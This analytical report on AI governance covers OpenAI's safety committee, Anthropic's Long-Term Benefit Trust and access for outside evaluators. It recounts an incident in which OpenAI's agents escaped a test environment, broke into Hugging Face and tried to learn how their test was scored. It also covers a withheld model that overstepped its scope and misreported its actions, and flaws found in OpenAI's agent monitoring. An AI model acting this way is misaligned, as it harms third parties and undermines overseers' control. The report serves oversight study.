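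The testimony gives too little detail to judge how much the delays mattered. Nobody has disclosed which models the committee held up, for how long, or what worried it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI added any safeguards during the wait. The committee may have requested the delays before October 2025, while it still worked under its weaker 2024 terms. The number of releases it reviewed is unknown, so two delays could be a large or small share.

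The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee's judgment, or that the requests did little to disrupt its plans. A three-day wait while staff rerun a test would hurt the company far less than a two-month wait while a rival launches first, and nothing public shows that the committee has ever asked for a delay of the second kind. Kolter also spoke of requests, and there is no public case in which the committee formally ordered management to stop when management wanted to go ahead.

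### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the committee

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' abilities in what was supposed to be a closed testing environment. For the committee, the weeks before the break-in matter more than the break-in itself, because staff had several warnings that the environment was not secure. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's review, which relies mostly on OpenAI's reports and talks and on press coverage.

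| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew or decided |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed contact between agents that were meant to be isolated, but did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agent activity crashed an internal server, which staff then patched |
| 7 July | Staff resumed the cyber evaluations |
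| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, before OpenAI had realised that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident |

Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the break-in. The group had campaigned against the restructuring, and warnings look clearer afterwards, but some of its evidence does not depend on hindsight. An OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI also acknowledged that its automated monitors of models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations, although it had earlier stressed the importance of monitoring.

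It is not known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings. Its right to information may not have helped, because its chair, Kolter, receives what the company's board receives. Incident staff deciding on a Saturday in June whether to stop a test would not normally write to a board. If management did not report the problem to the board, the agreements would not have brought it to Kolter's attention. Dismissed employees have written to the committee directly, but such letters are a poor substitute for regular reports.

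The committee's mandate did cover this, however, because it includes safety processes during development, and monitoring a dangerous evaluation is such a process. The committee could ask which tests the monitors covered without first hearing of an incident. If the members asked and accepted a bad answer, or heard about the July crash and let the evaluations resume, their judgment failed. If nobody told them and they did not ask, they lacked information that they had the authority to demand. Outsiders cannot tell which happened.

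The power to halt a release was of no direct use because the harm came from a model that OpenAI was still testing. To prevent it, the committee would have had to use its less specific power to require safeguards, and do so for a technical decision that staff made within days. A veto over launches gives a committee a natural moment to step in, which it lacks during months of internal testing.

OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. By early September 2026, the company had not disclosed what the committee had done in response, and it described that summer's training pauses as its own decisions. OpenAI also promised to update its main safety framework, which still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The company now had a second, narrower framework as well.

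By November the company had added safety reviews at more points. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. These reviews would give the committee more of the natural occasions to act that it lacked in July. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be" reviewed with its internal advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear whether the committee must see any of them. Bonta, who had negotiated the committee's written powers, sued OpenAI the same month and cited the Hugging Face incident, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

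### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The other three members of his committee therefore belonged to the board whose decisions they were supposed to check. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but this power is weak because its directors would mostly be removing themselves. Investors can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could therefore remove a committee member who displeased them from the company's board, but not from the nonprofit's.

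Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial links to the company or its market. It included D'Angelo because Quora's chatbot service is a large OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring, adds that he held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. None of this proves that any director decided a safety question badly. In July 2026 OpenAI added two more directors to both boards, each of whom runs a bank that buys OpenAI's products.

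The Foundation gains financially when the company grows. It held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that the extra shares might bias the committee towards speed. The agreements partly address this by barring directors from weighing the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation, in safety decisions. The Foundation's money also goes to charity rather than to its directors. But the temptation remains, because more money for charity is easy to describe as good for the mission.

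The most practical doubt may be about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors with other careers, and there is no public evidence that anyone works for them full time. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, whom the company does employ, so the remark may mean less than it seems to, but it is still an odd description of a body that can stop the company's releases.

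Company staff can do much of the committee's work, and in 2024 OpenAI promised the members regular contact with its safety and security teams. But these employees report to the managers whose decisions the committee reviews, and they choose what to put in a briefing. With two or three analysts of its own, the committee could have checked which evaluations ran without monitors. Under the agreements, the nonprofit's board can demand such help, and its decision on what it needs is final. If the committee has no staff, the directors have either not asked for any or not insisted.

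Defenders of the overlap argue that a director who sits on both boards hears about a planned release early and can object while the plan is still easy to change. Outside directors with no seat at the company might learn of the plan only when they received the final report. On paper, directors of both boards also have the same duty on safety questions, which is to consider only the mission. The agreements require annual training on these duties, though the company's compliance officer helps give it.

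The most substantial reply came on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher, formerly at OpenAI, who does not sit on the company's board. The agreements required OpenAI to have a second director serving only the nonprofit by late October, so his appointment came about six weeks early. OpenAI Report Card calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's now eleven directors still serve on both boards.

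Christiano, who sits on the committee, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers could improve matters on their own, including by "slowing development as necessary". Few people with these views have had a formal say over a leading developer's releases.

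One member cannot order a halt alone, however. If the other four have stayed, Christiano and Kolter are two of five, and OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules. Christiano can ask better questions than a non-specialist, object in meetings, or resign publicly. He asked outsiders not to read his appointment as an endorsement and to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's confidentiality is a problem by that standard, because outsiders can see almost nothing it does.

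### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than three weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The new model was less lazy than its predecessors but more likely to overstep.

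With a finished model, a planned release date and a safety objection, this case could show the committee at work. But public accounts attribute the decision to the company. CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, without saying who made the decision. In November OpenAI again said it had chosen to hold the model back because it needed "more time to meet our safety standards". Under the company's framework, management makes such decisions and the committee oversees them. The committee's members may well have seen the test results, but nobody has said that they asked for the delay.

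The committee might have influenced the decision anyway, because the possibility of a veto can affect what management does, and the committee had a new member who was openly worried. OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face incident and from politicians, and it had just disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their limits. Any of these could explain the decision. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but only weak evidence of the committee's influence.

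In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The committee was supposed to partly address that objection. It is part of OpenAI, but it is accountable to a public mission and can overrule the people who profit from a launch. If the committee did make the decision, OpenAI missed an easy chance to show that its oversight works.

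OpenAI's first annual report would be an obvious place to explain how the committee has used its power to delay releases. The agreements require a report at least once a year, which made the first due around the end of October 2026. The coalition Not For Private Gain found none in early September, and later news coverage does not mention one, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI has published it. The coalition asked OpenAI to use the report to set out when the committee had delayed models, what staff and budget it had, and what it learned about the failures before the Hugging Face break-in. It also asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a public share offering, which the company's finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner. The agreements only require the report to cover "progress toward its mission", so OpenAI could comply without addressing any of these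 points or mentioning the committee.

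## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its power to choose directors

Unlike OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's main oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, cannot give orders about any model. It elects most of Anthropic's directors, who can give such orders.

### How one share fills four seats

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these rules push directors to put stockholders' money first. It considered this a problem for an AI company, whose products may harm people who have no contract with it and so cannot bargain with it. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could legally consider the public's interests, but only stockholders could replace a director who ignored them.

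Anthropic issued a special class of stock, Class T, to the trust alone. Class T pays nothing and carries no vote on general stockholder business, but its holder can elect and remove a set number of directors. That number grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised money, and Anthropic promised that it would reach a majority of the board within four years. The trustees choose directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive, who runs the company.

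The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee in 2026, and Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who still chairs the trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and management has no announced vote. A trustee who displeases the company can therefore stay as long as the other trustees agree. The drawback is that no outsider can correct the trustees if they drift or keep choosing people like themselves.

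By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who filled them from the certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out a company's shares and voting rights. Common stockholders had elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock, mostly investors, had elected one. The other four seats belonged to the trust. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, held two of them. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, held the third, which loops assigned to the trust by elimination. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, resigned in May.

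While that seat was empty, the board had six directors, and the trust's three could only match the other three. For about five months, then, the trust had the right to a majority but did not have one. If the board had split along those lines, the certificate would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. No public evidence suggests that anyone stopped the trustees from filling the seat.

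### Why the trust has no veto

Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic plans to release a dangerous model on Friday. They can try to persuade the directors they elected, and if enough directors agree, the board can tell management to wait. If the directors refuse, the trustees have to remove them, find and elect replacements, and give the new directors time to understand the case. The model would probably be out before the new board met. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive either.

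The trust suits slower questions, such as whether Anthropic spends enough on security or whether its chief executive has stopped taking safety seriously. Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range issues, not daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they would make sure that leaders had a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market.

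The arrangement also protects directors. Investors will be angry at a director who votes for an expensive delay, but they cannot vote out one whom the trust elected. In the earlier inequality, this weakens a director's personal reason to break a promise, even if the company would gain just as much from breaking it. Directors who know that the trustees can remove them may also act before anyone asks them to.

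It is less clear what a director must do with this protection. OpenAI's directors have to ignore stockholders' returns on safety questions, while Anthropic's have to balance those returns against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic told investors that the law protects its board from liability if the board considers all three and makes an informed, disinterested decision. A director could therefore defend either a release or a delay. Stockholders can sue a board that neglects the public benefit only if they hold at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. The trust's Class T stock has no economic value, so it is doubtful that it would help the trust meet that test. Members of the public cannot sue on this ground.

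Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust describes "protective provisions" that require the company to notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the business, but mentions no right to refuse them. On loops' reading, the certificate in force in early October 2026 had the same design. Under it, Anthropic must warn the trust before, for instance, it transfers a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changes hands. The trust can then use the time to act through its directors. Some coverage, such as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the trust more power than this, describing it as able to stop company decisions.

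The clearest right of refusal that loops found concerns the trust's own stock, which nobody can convert into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. "Stop" may therefore be shorthand for what a majority of directors can do. The unpublished trust agreement, or the new certificate that Anthropic needed for its share sale, could contain an actual power of consent, in which case Bilanz was right. Until such a clause is found, the safer assumption is that the trust gets early notice of major decisions and can replace the people who make them.

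### Could stockholders undo the trust?

In 2024 the website AI Lab Watch published a post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It added that the company had not shown the trust could "actually do anything that stockholders don't like".

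The missing detail was the size of the majority needed to abolish the trust. If it were 85% of votes (an invented figure), a modest group of loyal shareholders could protect the trust, whereas at 55% a few large investors might be able to abolish it in a week. The trustees would know this whenever they considered displeasing those investors. The post argued that it is hard to design a trust that can withstand people with enormous sums at stake, so even well-meaning lawyers could have left this one powerless in practice. It did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith.

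A related post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reviewed an earlier version of the certificate and found it mostly standard. Its author, who admitted to lacking the background to spot a well-hidden loophole, expected the stockholders' power over the trust to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had kept private. In 2026, loops read the later version and reached the same conclusion, because nothing in it let other stockholders override the trust. The trust also appears to be a party to a private voting agreement, which might also limit whom it can elect.

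The trust's designers had already explained why stockholders should have such a power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by John Morley of Yale Law School and David Berger and Amy Simmerman of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, presumably because after that they would be bargaining with people they had chosen. A supermajority of stockholders, meaning a fixed share well above half, can make changes without the trustees.

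Morley, Berger and Simmerman called this last route a "failsafe" against the trustees. The trustees elect their own successors and answer to nobody else, so without a failsafe the investors would have no remedy if the trustees used their majority badly. The design was also new, and its designers described it as a modest experiment, so making the trust impossible to undo would have locked in any faults. As a compromise, they set a threshold that rises as the trust gains power, so that stockholders could correct early mistakes fairly easily but would find it harder to interfere once the technology was more dangerous.

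This is a good reason to have a failsafe, and investors might well have refused to fund the company without one. But it does not explain why the public could not know the size of the majority. The designers also had a professional interest in the scheme, since Wilson Sonsini advised Anthropic at the time and is among its counsel for the share sale.

The criticism continued in June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Fortune (2026) described a paper that found Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, although it had not solved the underlying conflict between mission and money. The article called the investors' power to end the trust a "kill switch".

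### What the share sale disclosed

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company must file before selling shares to the American public, appeared on 26 October. It describes five classes of stock, and the trust is no longer the only unusual stockholder.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary holders | One per share | Yes |
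| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders, "Founder LLC" | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The important addition is the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote. Each co-founder still in the group has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. Dario Amodei therefore needs the support of only three other co-founders. Class A holders have the other 49.9%, but outsiders have less than that because the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options.

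The founders' 50.1% also counts in elections for the three seats that the trust does not control. In 2023 Anthropic created one of these seats for investors so that their views would be represented on the board "into the future". After the share sale, the founders could outvote everyone else for that seat. Public investors who want Anthropic to be more or less cautious can do little except sell their shares.

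This partly eases the concern of critics in the 2024 dispute, who feared that large outside investors would overrule the trust, because the filing leaves those investors with little say. The holders of Class N are mainly strategic partners and have no general vote. Amazon, one of the largest backers, agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to documents attached to the filing and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

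But the power to overrule the trust still exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can use it if the employees join them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, the failsafe that its designers presented as a protection for investors against the trustees now rests largely with the managers whom the trustees are supposed to oversee, together with their staff.

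How worrying this is depends on what one expects from the founders and the employees. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have since pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They may defend the mission better than trustees who meet occasionally. They also cannot end the trust without the support of employees, many of whom joined because they care about safety.

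OpenAI's staff reversed Altman's dismissal, which is a reason not to rely on the trust's power to choose directors. Anthropic's employees own shares, so a trust that replaced directors to delay a profitable model would reduce the value of their savings. A popular chief executive could easily present the trustees as outsiders who do not understand the work. The founders and staff might be right in such a dispute. But an oversight body is most useful when the people inside a company agree with one another and are mistaken, and that is also when founders and employees could combine against it.

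The balance of power will shift if the founders leave. Once most have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so nobody can replace all of it at once (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the filing). Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The filing also allows the Class T share to end or pass to somebody with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but the trustees could no longer remove them for failing to do so.

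The same report described a board safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither works for Anthropic, and both hold seats that the trust fills, which gives the trustees more direct influence over safety decisions than their share of board seats alone provides. The committee's membership does not show whether it could hold back a model, as OpenAI's committee can. Both directors also have demanding careers elsewhere and, like Kolter's colleagues, must rely on staff who report to management.

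Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some Nasdaq rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, whose members would otherwise have had to be independent. An arrangement meant to make the board more independent of commercial interests thus let a senior manager join one of the board's committees.

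Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. That day, one Class T share still carried the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### What the trustees have done

Most of the trust's known acts are appointments. It put Kreps on the board, and later Hastings, Narasimhan and apparently Liddell. In January 2026 it chose a new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California who was then leading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Anthropic, 2026).

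These people have experience running large institutions, and none of them made a career in AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that at least one of the trust's directors had shown no concern about catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz more mildly called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trust's choices have some merit. In a crisis, a director's main task may be to make a chief executive answer awkward questions, which people who have run companies know how to do. Narasimhan also comes from an industry that cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has accepted the evidence for its safety. But a director without technical expertise has to learn what to ask from Anthropic's own safety staff or from outside evaluators such as METR, which has worked inside the company. Christiano, a former trustee,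 could judge the technical evidence himself, but the board has few such specialists.

There is no known case of the trust removing a director, or of Anthropic delaying a release because the trustees objected. The public record would look the same whether the trustees had always agreed with management, changed its mind in private, or deferred to it. Outsiders can see how the trustees used their power only in the case of the vacancy. It reflects poorly on them, because they left a seat empty during the months when Anthropic was rearranging its voting rights for the share sale.

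A better test came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and weakened its earlier promise to pause development. The trustees' job is to keep commercial pressure from displacing the mission, so they had good reason to examine that change. It is unclear whether Anthropic consulted them and, if so, what they advised. *The Filing*, a post on the anonymous blog thesythesis.ai, states that the trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports. Such a right would be valuable because the trustees could check management's claims independently, but the blog is weak evidence and nobody has reported the trust using this right.

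The share sale has made Anthropic's safety promises more expensive to keep. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and owes roughly $70 billion of that within a year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A delay of a few weeks would hardly threaten the company, but a pause of a year or more might.

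On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Mowshowitz had read the registration statement to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier of AI on its own. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would hold back an unsafe model, and the filing ruled out a general slowdown while rivals carried on. If the company broke his promise, the trustees could replace four directors. The founders would still choose the other three, and could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

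## Outside evaluators and what they may see and publish

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees can respond to a broken promise only if they learn of it, and both depend heavily on company staff for information. Outside evaluators can give them a second source. Two of the most active are METR, the nonprofit that compared the safety frameworks, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who build and use them.

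An evaluator cannot stop a release. It can raise p, the chance that a developer is caught breaking a promise, but only if it notices the breach and can report it to people who will penalize the company. Publication rights therefore matter as much as access. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a company gains 100 by breaking a promise and loses 150 if the public finds out. An evaluator notices nine in ten breaches, but its contract lets it publish only six in ten of those. The chance of exposure is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the expected loss is 81, so the company can still expect to gain by breaking the promise. If the evaluator could publish nine in ten, the expected loss would be about 122 and the company would do better to keep its promise.

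A private report to management can still help when a breach came from carelessness, because managers can fix the problem once they learn of it, but it does little when managers chose the breach. An evaluator could also report to a body with a veto, such as OpenAI's committee, and give it an account that managers had not written.

### Short tests before release

Until 2026, most outside evaluation consisted of testing a model shortly before its launch. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It listed the testers of its o3 model in answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the British and American government institutes received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates.

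*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR's early work for developers was not an audit, that METR did it under non-disclosure agreements, and that nobody expected it to affect a release. Developers had given METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but no formal arrangement entitled it to either. METR's team had written that judging GPT-4 reliably would require testing the final version and training it further themselves.

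METR also had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, and less than it had for an earlier model, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR warned that its results might understate what the models could do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

More testing time before launch would not have covered models that a developer uses only internally, as METR argued in January 2025. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supported this argument. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-launch test would have missed that model.

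Government institutes have an advantage over private evaluators because taxpayers fund them, so they do not need a developer's business. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers still choose whether to give them access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two security weaknesses and at first thought neither was useful to an attacker. After further analysis, its staff combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. A team with only a few days to test might have stopped at the first conclusion.

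Developers also controlled much of what the public learned. In the spring of 2026, METR ran a pilot with four developers that covered each company as a whole instead of a single model. The developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each developer then received a private report and decided which non-public information METR could disclose. A developer could also leave the pilot without any announcement, so readers cannot know whether another company started and withdrew.

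Anthropic had gone a little further by letting METR judge its redactions, the passages a company removes before publication. In March 2026 METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether one of its models might sabotage the company's work, and assessed whether the removals were justified. But reviewing redactions does not cover information that a developer leaves out of its report altogether, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows. Anthropic's next report contained no redactions. It relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether the company should have published more of them.

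### Six days inside OpenAI

Outsiders had far more access in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let in two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail.

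The agreement listed seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had asked for one of these, whether the design of its own test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The questions therefore dealt mostly with the agents, and the investigators had no mandate to find out why staff had let the evaluations resume after the July crash or whether OpenAI had kept its safety commitments.

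The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators reported that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it gave them 1,196 records, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the unauthorised message board. The investigators then substantially revised and expanded their report. If they had left after two days, they would have based their published conclusions on a small sample selected by the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the rest, which nothing in the agreement seems to have required.

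With the larger set, the investigators could establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers, which nobody outside OpenAI could have concluded without the records of the agents' reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

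Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had put off limits even to its own researchers, and they had to request data instead of looking for it themselves. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that same model had made up about 5% of the agents under investigation. The team caught several mistakes in the analysis by the agents doing the reading. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

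METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. But they could state on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

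Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that a developer who disliked their report might not invite outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this possibility had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, but an evaluator that takes no fee can still feel pressure because it needs the company's permission to come back.

OpenAI set different terms for a second exercise in the same weeks. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, although they had not verified this. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad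 summary in October. The agreement for this exercise barred the two nonprofits from revealing what OpenAI had redacted, whereas their agreement for the first let them tell readers about redactions.

### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

In September 2026 the heads of both companies made promises that would have removed many of these limits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in an essay that outside evaluators should work inside AI laboratories with nearly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

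Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in a public letter. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by newer ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

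The companies feared losing trade secrets because an evaluator who sees how one developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, METR also disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believed they had not reached sensitive information. The companies therefore discussed having employees observe evaluators and barring evaluators embedded in one laboratory from working in another at the same time. There are so few qualified evaluators that a strict ban could leave some developers without one.

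Trade secrets are also hard to separate from safety evidence. If a training method teaches a model to cheat, a description of the method is both commercially valuable and the best explanation of the danger. This problem had already come up in August, when OpenAI redacted some of what Wijk and colleagues wrote about how the company trained and used the research model behind the break-in.

On 14 October METR published proposals on outside evaluators' access and freedom to publish. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose limits on access and redactions. Employees are unlikely to describe a manager's mistake while the manager listens, and a warning published after a release cannot affect that release. METR also wanted evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models to have code and computing systems comparable to those of an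 employee studying the same question. A separate proposal described a broad survey of a developer's models for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct their makers did not intend. The survey would also examine internal incidents.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its programme the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. The company can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encouraged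 its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. It was also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, and working out terms with Faculty,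 an AI company owned by Accenture.

The tiers let Anthropic build trust with an evaluator before showing it everything. But because only some evaluators can publish without the company's permission, readers of a published review need to know which tier it came from. If Anthropic withheld permission to publish an unfavourable review from the lowest tier, readers would have no way to learn that the review existed.

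Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic picked METR and, as far as anyone has reported, could end the arrangement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people with an employee's access will have too many documents to read and will leave much of the material unread. Krell was commenting from outside, but the August investigation supports him, since its three researchers could not read the records of a single incident without handing most of the work to AI agents.

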